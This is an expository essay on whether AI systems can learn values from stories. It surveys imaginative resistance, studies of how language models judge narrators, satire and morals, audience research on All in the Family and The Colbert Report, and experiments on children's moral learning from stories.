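A reader has to know that slavery is wrong to see the irony in *Huckleberry Finn*, but a machine that learns values from stories was supposed to get this knowledge from the stories. A reader who already condemns slavery can still learn something less obvious from Huck, such as how a decent person can feel guilty about a good act. But that reader's more basic values have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from more straightforward books.

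### Readers who refuse to go along

Human readers have some protection against narrators who praise cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Jack and Jill are arguing in the fast lane of a motorway and holding up traffic. Craig shoots them, and the traffic recovers. The narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing, because Jack and Jill should have argued somewhere else.

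Readers accept the traffic jam, the gun and the shooting because the author says so, but they balk at the last sentence. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Authors can ordinarily make anything true in a story, including talking mice and flying cars, so it is puzzling that they can't make Craig's act right by saying it was. Tamar Szabó Gendler describes the effect as a "doubling of the narrator". Readers want to reply, "That's what you think," because they take the claim as the narrator's opinion rather than as a fact about the story.

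Philosophers disagree about why this happens. Kendall Walton thinks that readers *can't* imagine what the author asks, because whether an act is wrong depends on facts about the act, and we can't make sense of the same facts supporting a different moral verdict. Gendler's original explanation was that readers *won't* imagine it. People take things from realistic fiction into their own lives, such as medical facts from a hospital drama, and they don't want to take this outlook with them. If Gendler is right, resistance filters out some of a story's lessons before they affect readers' real decisions, and a machine that learns from stories badly needs a similar filter.

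Sceptics reply that imaginative resistance arises only in contrived examples with no context. The philosopher Kathleen Stock discusses a story in which Giselda kills her baby and the narrator says this was right because it was a girl. Stock argues that the claim becomes intelligible if girls in that town inevitably face terrible slavery. But Giselda's act is then a mercy killing, so Stock seems to concede that readers were right to resist the original claim. In the two studies reported in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014) found that ordinary readers do show resistance, but that it depends on genre. According to a summary by OnFiction (2014), people who could not personally accept the morality of a Greek myth also found it hard to imagine, and struggled to accept it as true even within the story. Readers who knew more Greek myths had less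 trouble. Familiarity with myths may therefore weaken a reader's resistance to their morality, and the same may be true of a language model, which is trained on more myths than any person has read.

Readers may also resist imagining strange claims as much as morally wrong ones. A blog post on later experiments, *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, reports that people found it at least as hard to imagine that 7 + 5 both does and does not equal 12 as to imagine that Giselda was right. If strangeness causes the resistance, readers will be slow to resist familiar wrongs.

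Bradford Skow's example supports this worry. In the children's novel *My Side of the Mountain*, a fourteen-year-old runs away to live alone in the wild. His father turns up months later, admires the boy's new life and goes home the next day. Skow didn't object to this when he first read the book and thinks most readers don't, although many would call it bad parenting if asked. On his theory, readers resist a moral judgement only when its correctness is a salient question for them.

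### Does a machine have any such brake?

The story-based reward systems had no way to register whether storytellers approved of an event. Quixote counted events, so if enough of its storytellers had included Craig's shooting, the agent would have earned points for it whether or not they said it was right.

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and each correction makes the words that actually came next more probable. The model learns to predict "Craig did the right thing" like any other sentence, and no step in this procedure lets it reject the sentence. But the training text also contains reviews and arguments in which people object to such claims, so a model can learn to object too. That would help when someone asks the model to judge a story, but it is much less clear that it would protect the model while it is learning from one.

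Some older models had trouble writing stories around invented facts that human readers usually accept without difficulty. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024) describes asking models to write stories in which a false statement was true. One of them, a version of Mistral 7B, mostly wrote stories in which the statement was false and a single character believed it. This resembles Gendler's doubling, except that the model did it to an invented fact.

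*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides better evidence about moral claims. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged each post and several altered versions of it. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

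That is a weak check, and it is triggered by an explicit statement of innocence that a skilful narrator would avoid. The way the story was told had a much larger effect. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as verdicts changed when the models read the same text again. Retelling the same conflict from a neutral first-person or third-person point of view altered 24.3%.

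The models also blamed narrators much less when nobody asked for a verdict. In a sample of 1,200 cases, they put the fault on the narrator alone 38.2% of the time when asked for a verdict and then an explanation, but only 9.2% of the time when given the story with no instructions. Tact must explain part of the difference, since the models were replying to the narrator and mostly offered support and advice. Still, the pattern looks a lot like Skow's theory, and nobody asks a model learning from a novel whether the narrator was right.

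Taking on the narrator's role makes a model even less critical of the narrator. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o gave narrators an average moral score of 2.72 when it judged from outside, where a higher score means less blame. The score rose to 3.30 when GPT-4o was told to imagine being the narrator and fell to 1.82 when it was told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. A machine that learns by playing the protagonist may therefore judge that character more leniently.

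### How well models detect unreliable narrators

Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, built the first dataset for this task. It contains 817 first-person texts, including 499 snippets of fiction; the rest are blog posts, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. Ten annotators with a background in English literature labelled each text for three kinds of unreliability. In the table below, the first column lists what a program had to identify, and the last column roughly estimates what random guessing would score on the same labels. Scores are F1, averaged over categories on a scale of 0 to 100, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

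| Kind of unreliability | Best score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal habits that suggest doubt, such as hedging, digressions or a defensive tone | 63.9 | about 47 |
| Contradiction by another character, or an unreliable past self who hasn't changed | 35.8 | about 26 |
| A stock type: naïf (blind to wrongs), madman, pícaro (a cunning rogue) or clown (who recasts events in a new light) | 30.8 | about 18 |

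The models did worst on the stock types, which required them to infer the narrator's state of mind. They often labelled narrators as madmen merely for describing emotions, and they looked for contradictions from other characters when there were none. The dataset labels Huck a naïf in the raft passage, and Brei and colleagues used that passage as the example of a naïf in their instructions to the models. After being given it, the smaller Llama model scored only 16.6 at recognising other naïfs, about what guessing would give.

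Most of these models were small, and all are now old. The choice of labels is a more lasting problem. A narrator who admits that his memory is poor counts as unreliable, although the admission is honest. The annotators classified one hotel guest as a pícaro for making clever remarks about a disappointing free breakfast. The definition excludes deliberate liars. So even a perfect score would reveal little about whether the author approves of what a narrator does.

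Newer models do much better on a related task that comes closer to testing for approval. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, collected 1,000 articles from two satirical news sites, *The Onion* in the United States and *The Betoota Advocate* in Australia. They asked models what each article was really about, what its narrator presented on the surface, what the implied author believed, and how the gap between the two created the satire. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers out of 5.

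Four small models averaged only about 2 for identifying the real target of the satire. They often repeated the article's invented people and events as though they were real. Three of the four also each assigned a single narrator type to most articles from both sites. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, tested on 100 of the Australian articles, averaged 4.14 and 4.54 for the target and almost 5 for the implied author's belief. Human markers checked answers from only one small model, but they gave higher marks than Gemini on every measure, so Gemini's high marks for the GPT models are probably not just leniency. Small models usually gained even more from instructions that had the same four steps but didn't mention narrators, so Booth's vocabulary wasn't essential.

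So a strong current model can often infer an author's beliefs from a narrator who doesn't share them. But Gupta and colleagues told the models that the articles were satire, and novelists don't usually announce their irony. Recognising satire without being told is a separate skill. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), which uses sentences that mix languages, the mid-sized Gemma 4 31B was right 62.4% of the time without special training and 73.9% with it. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tested 17 models on 236 questions written by linguists and literary scholars, also lists literary framing among the models' weaknesses.

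*From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes tests built on questions such as "Why is this passage ironic?" in place of fixed labels. Such questions would suit the raft passage much better, because a machine would learn from the label "naïf" only that Huck misjudges things and would still have to work out that he was right to lie.

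## What real readers and viewers take from a main character

Readers may not see through a narrator even when the writer invites them to. Critics have argued about how much readers contribute to a text's meaning, and psychologists have tested what readers take from it.

### How much the reader contributes

Reader-response theory is a school of criticism that developed in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly in Germany and the United States. Its central claim is that the meaning of a text depends on the reader, though its proponents disagreed about how much.

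Wolfgang Iser thought that a literary text leaves gaps, which readers fill from their own knowledge, although the words limit what will fit. The raft passage in *Huckleberry Finn* leaves such a gap, because nobody in it says that slavery is wrong. Fluck explains in *Why We Need Fiction* that a novel describes a made-up world, so its readers can't check an interpretation against reality, as someone reading a bus timetable can check it against the buses. They therefore can't hope to arrive at one stable meaning, and Iser concluded that people don't read literature primarily for its meaning.

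Hans Robert Jauss, who was more interested in history, complained in *Literary History as a Challenge to Literary Theory* that Marxist and formalist critics gave the audience "an extremely limited role". In his own theory, readers come to a work with a "horizon of expectations", formed by the other works they know and the conventions of their time. When those expectations change, readers can judge the same text differently. Frazier and colleagues allowed for something like this when they left out the older *Goofus & Gallant* strips.

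Stanley Fish went furthest, concluding that readers' shared habits of interpretation produce what they find in a text. In 1971 he told a class on religious poetry that a list of surnames left on the blackboard from a linguistics class was a poem, and the students found religious symbolism in it. A sceptic could reply that the students were obliging a teacher, and that no amount of training would lead anyone to read Riedl's story about John at the bank as a story about whaling. Fish could answer that readers agree about John's story because they all have the same habits. The dispute matters less for a machine than it seems to, because both sides expect readers who share conventions to agree, and neither claims that other readers will.

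### Identifying with a hero without admiring him

Jauss also distinguished several ways in which audiences identify with a hero, which Tilg, Aurnhammer and Feitscher (2024), in *Hero Narratives*, discuss as "identification patterns". They also describe a common heroic plot, in which an exiled heir to a throne comes back, saves the country from its enemies and wins recognition. The same plot can illustrate all five of Jauss's kinds:

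- In *associative* identification, people take a part themselves, as in a game or a ceremony. Children who act out the heir's return may be just as happy to play the invaders.
- In *admiring* identification, the heir is close to perfect and the audience looks up to him as a model.
- In *sympathetic* identification, he is an ordinary, flawed man, and people feel for him as one of themselves.
- In *cathartic* identification, he suffers or gets into trouble. The audience weeps or laughs, and the release leaves people free to reflect on what they have seen.
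- In *ironic* identification, the story offers the audience a hero and then spoils him, perhaps by making the heir a fraud, so that people start to wonder why they wanted a hero.

Only admiring identification treats the hero's conduct as an example to follow, though sympathy can also have moral effects, such as a feeling of solidarity with people like him. Jauss thought that even admiration could go wrong, when people copy what a hero does without trying to live up to what made him admirable. A robot rewarded for matching a protagonist's acts copies in this way.

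The scheme is a critic's classification, so it doesn't measure how common each kind is. But it shows why asking people whether they "identify with" a character is a poor way to find out what they approve of.

### Archie Bunker and Stephen Colbert

The hit 1970s American comedy *All in the Family* had a bigot, Archie Bunker, as its main character. Its creator, Norman Lear, wanted viewers to laugh at Archie's prejudices. The network, CBS, reported from an opinion survey that most people enjoyed the programme and took no offence. Cinema Scholars' *The Societal Reception of ALL IN THE FAMILY* recounts that this survey led the social psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach to look more closely at what viewers saw in the programme.

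Their study, published in 1974, sampled American teenagers and Canadian adults and compared the more prejudiced viewers with the less prejudiced. Both groups found the programme funny. But according to Longreads, most of the bigoted viewers didn't see it as satire. They identified with Archie's perspective, thought he won the arguments and saw nothing wrong with his ethnic slurs.

The viewers who agreed with Archie approved of his conduct and had no need of moral disengagement, since they saw nothing to excuse. The fans in Seipel's interviews, by contrast, stood by an antihero while objecting to what he did. Premise 3 is that tellers and audiences approve of what protagonists do, but here part of the audience approved while Lear, the teller, did not. A machine that copied Archie because he was the main character would have pleased these viewers and appalled Lear. The survey can't show whether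 the programme made anyone more prejudiced, because the viewers who agreed with Archie may have held those opinions before they watched it.

Stephen Colbert's programme *The Colbert Report* was harder to interpret. Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator and rarely broke character. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 American students a three-minute clip of him interviewing Amy Goodman, a liberal radio host. He introduces her as a "super liberal lefty" and claims that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong. The students placed their own politics on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and rated statements about Colbert from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

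The more conservative the students were, the more they tended to think Colbert meant what he said about liberals and personally disliked liberal groups. Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny, though students overall were not very amused, with an average rating of 2.89. In the Columbia Journalism Review's summary, both groups think Colbert is on their side.

Newspapers took this to mean that conservatives didn't get the joke. LaMarre corrected them in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, saying that conservatives knew Colbert was parodying a conservative but believed his real target was liberal thinking. Unlike Archie's bigoted admirers, who mostly missed the satire, Colbert's conservative viewers recognised it but disagreed about its target. A machine that recognised irony perfectly would still have to work out who was being mocked.

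The effect of politics was quite small, however. On the statement that Colbert is socially conservative, each step toward the conservative end of the political scale raised the expected rating by 0.119, so a very conservative student would rate him about 0.7 points higher than a very liberal one would. Politics explained another 2.4% of the differences among students on that statement. On whether Colbert meant what he said, it explained another 6.3%, on top of the 16.8% explained by sex, earlier viewing and other background facts. Women were more likely than men to think he was sincere, and this difference was about as large as the effect of four steps along the political scale. Nobody had predicted it, and it suggests that political bias is not the whole explanation.

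LaMarre and colleagues also asked students about embedded journalists, who travel with military units and whom Colbert defends in the clip. Students who thought Colbert really favoured embedding were much more likely to favour it themselves. Statistically, this belief about Colbert accounted for the whole link between the students' politics and their opinion. Colbert may have influenced them, or they may have assumed he agreed with them. Everyone watched the same clip, so the study can't separate these explanations, and LaMarre and colleagues don't claim that beliefs about Colbert drive people's attitudes.

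### When an audience has no single opinion

Students' average rating for the statement that Colbert is conservative was 2.99, almost exactly neutral, with a standard deviation of 1.08. An even split between "disagree" and "agree" would have produced similar figures, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Other patterns would also fit, including one with a large undecided group. A machine that learned only the average would record the audience as having no opinion, even if nearly all the students had one.

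The same thing can happen with approval. If prejudiced viewers approve of Archie's slurs and other viewers condemn them, "what the audience approves of" has no single value. Recording a separate value for each group would be more accurate, but somebody would then have to decide which group the machine should please. The pharmacy robot can't avoid this question, because its customers won't all belong to one group.

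Archie and Colbert are poor guides to how often this happens, because researchers chose them as characters likely to divide an audience. LaMarre and colleagues point out that deadpan satire gives viewers unusually few clues to the satirist's own position. Jon Stewart, a satirist of the same period, would step out of character and laugh at himself, which made his position much easier to see.

People seem to agree fairly well about whether most characters are good or bad. The students who watched *Sorority Forever* rated the good character's behaviour far above the bad characters', which would be unlikely if they had disagreed much about who was who. Crowd workers also agreed on the comic's own label for most *Goofus & Gallant* scenes, even without knowing which boy they were looking at. Probably few viewers of *Casablanca* think the Nazi officer pursuing Victor Laszlo was in the right.

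This supports learning from stories. It means that disagreement among readers is no reason to give up on simple cases, such as whether customers should pay for their medicine. The small effect of politics on opinions of Colbert is weaker support than it looks, because it shows only that viewers didn't divide neatly along political lines. They could still have disagreed for other reasons, and a standard deviation above 1 on a five-point scale suggests that many did.

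### Changing whose side of the story people read

Viewers who agreed with Archie probably agreed with him already. Other researchers ask whether a story can move people towards a character's opinion just by following that character.

*Empathic Engagement with Narrative Fictions* (Coplan, 2004) reviews experiments showing that readers very readily adopt a protagonist's position. In one, Bill is sitting in the living room reading the paper when John joins him. Some people read that John "came into the room" and others that he "went into the room". Readers were slower with "went", which doesn't fit Bill's position inside the room, and they often misremembered it as "came". Young children made the same kind of mistake with familiar stories. Readers don't need a favourable opinion of Bill to adopt his position, since all they know about him is that he was reading the paper in the living room.

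Readers follow a character's feelings in a similar way. In an experiment by Harris and Martin, people who already knew the result of a character's brain scan read about the character waiting to hear it. They read a sentence about the character's emotions faster when it matched what the character believed than when it matched the facts. Coplan concludes that readers process at least some events from the character's point of view, but thinks it is too early to say how closely readers' own emotions follow the character's.

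De Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues (2012), in *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion*, tested whether a character's viewpoint also affects opinions. In their first experiment, 120 people read a story about two characters with opposing goals, told from the perspective of one or the other. The perspective changed whom readers identified with, and their attitudes afterwards tended to match that character's side. In the second, 200 people read a different story, about two characters with opposing opinions. In both experiments, identification statistically accounted for the effect of perspective on attitudes.

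If the tenant is a better person than the landlord, that is true in both versions, so a difference in character can't explain why readers of the two versions ended up with different attitudes. Readers may also have come to think better of whichever character they followed, but the perspective would have caused that judgement, so it wouldn't be independent evidence that the character deserved a better opinion.

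*Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion* reports two later experiments, each with 120 participants, that compared the effects of a story's perspective and the reader's similarity to the character. Half the readers of a story about a lawyer in a conflict were law students, and half the readers of a story about a family doctor were medical students. Both perspective and field of study affected identification. People therefore engage more with characters like themselves, even when the similarity, such as a shared field, is hardly a moral reason to side with them. Language models also seem to engage more with characters like themselves in the affinity effect.

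Braddock and Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis pooled experiments with many kinds of stories and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between reading a story and holding the attitude it supports. That accounts for under 4% of the variation in people's attitudes. The figure covers persuasion by stories in general, so the effect of perspective could be larger or smaller, but readers are unlikely to change their whole outlook because a tenant told the story.

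Even a small effect makes it harder to check premise 3 by surveying audiences. Suppose researchers show people a film in which a tenant forges a document to stop an eviction, then ask whether the forgery was acceptable. The answers will partly reflect the decision to tell the story from the tenant's side. If another director filmed the same events from the landlord's side, fewer viewers might accept the forgery. A machine trained on the first set of answers would pick up the film's influence on viewers, and its output might misrepresent what people think of forgery in general.

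Influence also doesn't require approval, since people can share a character's feelings without wanting to act on them. Coplan gives the example of a friend, Joe, whose paper a famous philosopher ridicules at a conference. She imagines Joe's humiliation and anger from his point of view, but she stays aware that these feelings are his and doesn't start defending herself to the philosopher. Coplan considers this separation between self and other part of empathy. A reward for acting like the protagonist omits that separation, because the machine earns points by doing what Joe would do.

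*Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* (Van Krieken, Hoeken and Sanders, 2017) offers a framework of the linguistic cues that lead readers to identify with a character. A program could use such cues and might become good at predicting which characters readers will identify with. The perspective experiments are a reason to keep that prediction separate from any estimate of which characters readers approve of.

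### What children learn from characters

If copying the protagonist works anywhere, it should work in stories for small children. Adults write many of these stories to teach a lesson, the characters are simple, and parents and teachers are there to help.

In a study by Larsen, Lee and Ganea, some preschool children heard a picture book about learning to share, with either animal or human characters. The University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin* reports that children gave away more than they had before the reading if they heard the human version, and less if they heard the animal version. Most children said the animals lacked human characteristics, but those who saw the animals as like people shared more. The researchers suggested that some children didn't act on the story because they didn't think the animals were like them.

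Russell and Cain, in *The Animals in Moral Tales*, tried to reproduce the result with 179 children aged three to seven at rural schools in the north-west of England. They made four versions of the same book. Two were about sharing, and the other two used matching pictures for a story about being too busy. Each child chose ten stickers, could secretly give some to other children, heard one of the books and retold it, and then got ten more stickers and another chance to give. These are the average numbers given away:

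| Book | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, about sharing | 1.84 | 2.30 |
| People, about sharing | 2.41 | 3.39 |
| Animals, about being busy | 1.64 | 2.11 |
| People, about being busy | 2.11 | 2.33 |

Children gave more after every book, including the ones with no lesson about sharing, so something other than the lesson must have caused much of the increase. Having a second set of stickers may have made them more generous. Giving rose most after the sharing book with human characters, as Larsen and colleagues would predict, but children varied so much that this could easily be chance. Russell and Cain found no effect of either the characters or the theme in their main analysis. In a later analysis that left out eight children, giving was slightly higher after the sharing books. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. It counts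 as a failed replication, though the schools, the ages and some of the methods differed from the original.

When the children retold the story, 87% mentioned its theme at least once, but those who mentioned it more often were no more generous. Kruse, Faller and Read (2020), in *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, similarly found that books personalised for each child led to no more sharing and no better understanding than the others. Liking a character isn't much help either. In *Storybook Characters' Influence on Story Comprehension*, 108 preschoolers understood a story better when it had human characters than when it had animals with animal names, but they preferred the animals.

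Other studies have found stronger effects. Russell and Cain cite research in which children told the truth more often after hearing about an honest character who fared well. Stories about dishonest protagonists who came to a bad end had no more effect than a morally neutral story, which casts some doubt on Riedl's idea that a learner could pick up values from villains who get what they deserve. In another study, Chinese children shared more after animal stories about generosity, whether or not the protagonist benefited from being generous. So animal characters can influence at least some children.

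The sharing book's lesson also depends on which part of the story a child copies. Its heroine, Little Raccoon, begins as "very selfish", and her favourite word is "mine". She reforms, like Baxter in *The Apartment*, but a child who copied her early behaviour would learn to keep all the stickers.

In a 2008 study, Mares and Acosta showed children an episode of the cartoon *Clifford the Big Red Dog* in which the dogs meet a newcomer with three legs. The dogs are unkind to him at first and afraid of catching "three-legged dog disease", but they eventually learn to accept him. The episode was supposed to teach children that they could make friends with disabled children, but many viewers gave details of the plot as the lesson instead (Bos, 2021). Utne Reader's *Mixed Messages in Children's Television Programming* quotes one child who thought the lesson was to be careful "not to get sick, not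 to get germs".

Bos attributes such mistakes mostly to children's difficulty in seeing cartoon animals as stand-ins for people, but the child who learned about germs had applied the story to people and taken the wrong part of it. A researcher quoted by UC Davis, whose experiments used programmes about inclusion, offers a simpler explanation. In 12 minutes of such a programme, children often see nine minutes of a problem, such as characters excluding someone, and three minutes or less of the solution. In those experiments, most of the children who hadn't seen an added segment stating the lesson outright expressed more exclusionary attitudes towards other children afterwards.

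## Other parts of a story that show approval

Adults who watch the *Clifford* episode about the three-legged dog know it isn't about germs, because the other dogs change their minds and accept the newcomer. That clue doesn't depend on which dog is the protagonist. Stories contain several such clues to what their authors approve of, but each is reliable only in some stories.

### How things end

The most obvious clue to an author's approval is what happens to characters who behave well or badly. The critic Thomas Rymer coined the phrase "poetic justice" in 1678 for endings that reward virtue and punish vice. When an author follows that rule, the ending almost labels the characters' behavior as good or bad. In "Hansel and Gretel", for example, the witch who means to cook the children dies in her own oven.

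Not every author follows the rule that stories should reward good characters and punish bad ones. *The Spectator* No. 40 (1711), by the essayist Addison, calls it a "ridiculous Doctrine" with no foundation in nature or reason. Shakespeare's Cordelia refuses to flatter her father, King Lear, and later comes back to rescue him, but her enemies have her hanged. In 1681 Nahum Tate rewrote the play so that she lives and marries. Cordelia is equally honest in both versions, so a machine that went by endings would learn from Tate that her honesty was good and from Shakespeare that it was bad. *The Spectator* No. 548 (1712) argues that a tragedy teaches a finer moral when a mostly virtuous man falls than when he triumphs. If so, an author can ruin a hero while admiring nearly everything he did.

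Guilty characters can also go free. In *Chinatown* (1974), a late example of film noir, the rich Noah Cross has murdered his former business partner and fathered a child by his own daughter. At the end he leaves with the child, and few viewers would take this as a sign that the film-makers admired him. Earlier noir films rarely ended this way, partly because of censorship. *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)*, a set of rules for Hollywood films, barred them from presenting crime in a way that created sympathy for it or made people want to imitate it. When a murderer dies in the last scene of a 1944 film, the ending may reflect what the censors would accept more than what the director thought.

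Small punishments can also make audiences fonder of the character who suffers them. In *Toy Story*, Woody kicks a checkers piece in a fit of jealousy, and it bounces off a wall and hits him in the face. According to *Moments for Perceptive Narration Analysis Through the Emotional Attachment of Audience* (2023), such moments neutralise the hostility an audience is starting to feel, whereas a character who keeps getting away with things becomes less popular. The bounce is good evidence that the film-makers disapprove of Woody's tantrum, even though it helps keep the audience on his side.

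### The cherry tree experiment

Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014), in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, tested whether children act on rewards and punishments in stories. An experimenter asked each of 268 Canadian children aged three to seven to guess what a toy was from its sound. The next toy's sound was a tune that gave no clue to what it was. The experimenter told the child not to peek at that toy and left the room for a minute, and 198 children peeked. The experimenter then came back, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked.

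Some children heard "Pinocchio", in which a puppet's nose grows when he lies. Others heard "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which a boy lies so often that nobody believes him when a real wolf comes and eats him. A third group heard "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which young George admits to cutting down the tree and his father praises his honesty. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which isn't about lying.

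Only the Washington story clearly helped, though Lee and colleagues had expected all three stories to work. Among children who had peeked, the odds of confessing (the number who confessed for each one who lied) were 3.13 times as high as in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.42 to 6.92. Tripling the odds doesn't triple the number of children who confess, and the researchers call the effect modest, with about 18% less lying.

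Lee and colleagues then read 60 more children a version in which George lies, and his father finds out, takes away his axe and says he is very disappointed. These children were not significantly more honest than the control group. The researchers conclude that stories promote honesty better by showing its rewards than by showing the bad consequences of lying.

That may be right, but changing the ending also meant changing what George did. The first group heard about an honest boy who wins praise and the second about a dishonest boy who loses his axe, so the second group had no honest boy to copy. A story in which George confesses and gets punished anyway would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the example. The experimenter also told children who heard the original story to be like George Washington, and told the others not to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf.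 Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the Washington story might not work without that instruction. They also measured honesty only immediately after the story.

A 1965 experiment by Bandura suggests that punishing a character affects what learners do more than what they know. Bandura showed children an adult behaving aggressively towards an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished imitated less of this behaviour. UTEP's *Albert Bandura* reports that once these children had an incentive to show what they had learned, they proved to have learned just as much of it as the others.

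### Who does the judging

A narrator can tell the reader what to think. Dickens's narrator calls Scrooge a "covetous, old sinner" near the start of *A Christmas Carol*, and Scrooge's behaviour soon confirms it. This clue can mislead when the narrator is unreliable, and some narrators give no verdict at all. Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, kills a man on a beach and describes it without moral comment, so a program looking for his opinion of the killing would find none. *SAGE* (2026), which uses language models to evaluate literature, treats the novel's power as dependent on withholding moral evaluation throughout.

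The characters who judge Meursault are not much of a guide to whether the story approves of him. At his trial the prosecutor dwells on his failure to cry at his mother's funeral, and many readers conclude that the court condemns him more for his coldness than for the killing. George Washington's father is a better guide, and so is a moral centre such as Dr Dreyfuss in *The Apartment*. But a program can hardly identify which characters are trustworthy without some standard of good behaviour.

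### Contrasting pairs and changes of heart

An author can also put two characters in the same situation and have them behave differently, as in *Goofus & Gallant*. This helps because the circumstances can't explain why one of them comes off better. However, the contrast shows only that the difference matters, and readers may disagree about which character is in the right. In Aesop's fable, a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a hungry grasshopper. *Lessons Without Borders?* gives two morals that readers might draw: that hard work pays off, which favours the ant, and that those with resources should share, which condemns it.

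A character's regret for an earlier act suggests that the author disapproves of it too. In the film *Maleficent*, which KUNC's *And the Moral of the Story Is* (2015) discusses, a fairy takes revenge on a king by cursing his baby daughter, then repents and wakes the princess. Maleficent is the protagonist during both acts, so we have to look at her repentance, rather than her role, to tell which one the film approves of. Regret is misleading in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the state tortures Winston Smith into loving the dictator he used to hate. Orwell plainly thinks Winston was right to hate him.

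To learn from a character's change of heart, a learner also has to connect the end of a story with its beginning. The psychologist Douglas Gentile thinks children aged two to five generally can't do this, so they may take in only the bad behaviour that comes first (Iowa State University, 2013). Quixote had a similar limitation, since its agent earned points for each event as it happened, whatever the characters later thought of it.

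### Stated morals

The simplest remedy is to state the lesson. According to The Conversation's *How Does Children's Programming Make the Moral of the Story Stick?*, a 30-second explanation shown before an episode about inclusion helped increase kind behaviour and reduce stigma.

But a stated moral doesn't always show whether the protagonist acted rightly. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 709 fables and short stories with their morals, mostly from the Western tradition. In one, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who removes it. A crane pulls it out, and the wolf tells her to be satisfied that she still has her head. The moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." Readers can tell from this that the wolf is wicked and that the crane shouldn't have expected a reward, but not whether she was wrong to help an animal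 in pain. Morals can also reflect outdated values, and Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced some that did.

### Combining the clues

Although each clue can mislead, several together can be strong evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine them. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that authors approve of 80% of what their protagonists do. For an act about which nothing else is known, the odds that the author approves are then 80 to 20, or 4. Suppose also that two clues appear this often:

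| Clue | Acts the author approves of | Acts the author disapproves of |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist later regrets the act | 5% | 40% |
| A trusted character condemns the act | 10% | 50% |

Each clue multiplies the odds by the first percentage divided by the second. If the protagonist regrets the act, the odds that the author approves of it fall from 4 (a probability of 80%) to 4 × 0.05/0.40 = 0.5, or 33%. If a trusted character also condemns it, they fall to 0.5 × 0.10/0.50 = 0.1, or about 9%.

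Multiplying like this assumes that the clues are independent once we know whether the author approves. This means that, among the acts an author approves of, a trusted character must condemn the regretted ones no more often than the rest, and the same must hold among the acts the author disapproves of. That is doubtful, since people often regret an act because someone they respect has criticised it. An author may also use both clues to emphasise a point.

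Suppose instead that trusted characters condemn 60% of the regretted acts the author approves of and 90% of the regretted acts the author disapproves of. The last step becomes 0.5 × 0.60/0.90 = 0.33, and those odds mean a 25% probability that the author approves. Disapproval is still more likely, but the probability of approval is nearly three times the result of the simple calculation.

The absence of clues is also evidence. The numbers in the table, again assuming independence, give an act that nobody regrets or condemns a 92% chance of approval. That inference would have been risky for American television in the 1990s. The *National Television Violence Study* examined more than 8,000 hours of programmes from 1994 to 1997 and found that 71% of violent scenes contained no remorse, criticism or penalty at the time. Over a third of violent programmes had bad characters who were never punished.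 "Good" characters started nearly 40% of the violent incidents, so selecting acts by the character's role wouldn't have filtered out the violence either.

### How well language models find the moral

A language model can look for all these clues at once, because it can read a whole story and infer its lesson. Marcuzzo and colleagues gave models each fable with five possible morals. The wrong answers included a moral from another fable with similar characters and a moral that GPT-4o had written from only the first tenth of the story. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, choosing correctly 84.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Nearly every model's most common mistake was choosing the moral based on the opening, which resembles the mistake Gentile describes in preschoolers.

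The models did worse when the researchers replaced the correct moral with "none of the other options". GPT-4o did best but chose that answer only 30.1% of the time. About a fifth of the morals it wrongly picked were ones it had called false when asked about them separately. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was more than a third. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original task also fell, from 84.0% to 71.7%, when the researchers made irrelevant changes to the fables by swapping the characters, inserting stray adjectives, and adding empty sentences such as "A fact is a fact" at the beginning and end.

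Some of these successes may come from memorisation. The fables were probably in most of the models' training data, often with the morals attached. Swapping only the characters lowered GPT-4o's score by less than two points, but this doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model trained on "The Tortoise and the Hare" might well recognise it with a snail and a rabbit. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), three models wrote Urdu stories from the titles of four well-known fables, and half of the 12 stories faithfully retold the original, which gives some idea of how familiar such fables are to models.

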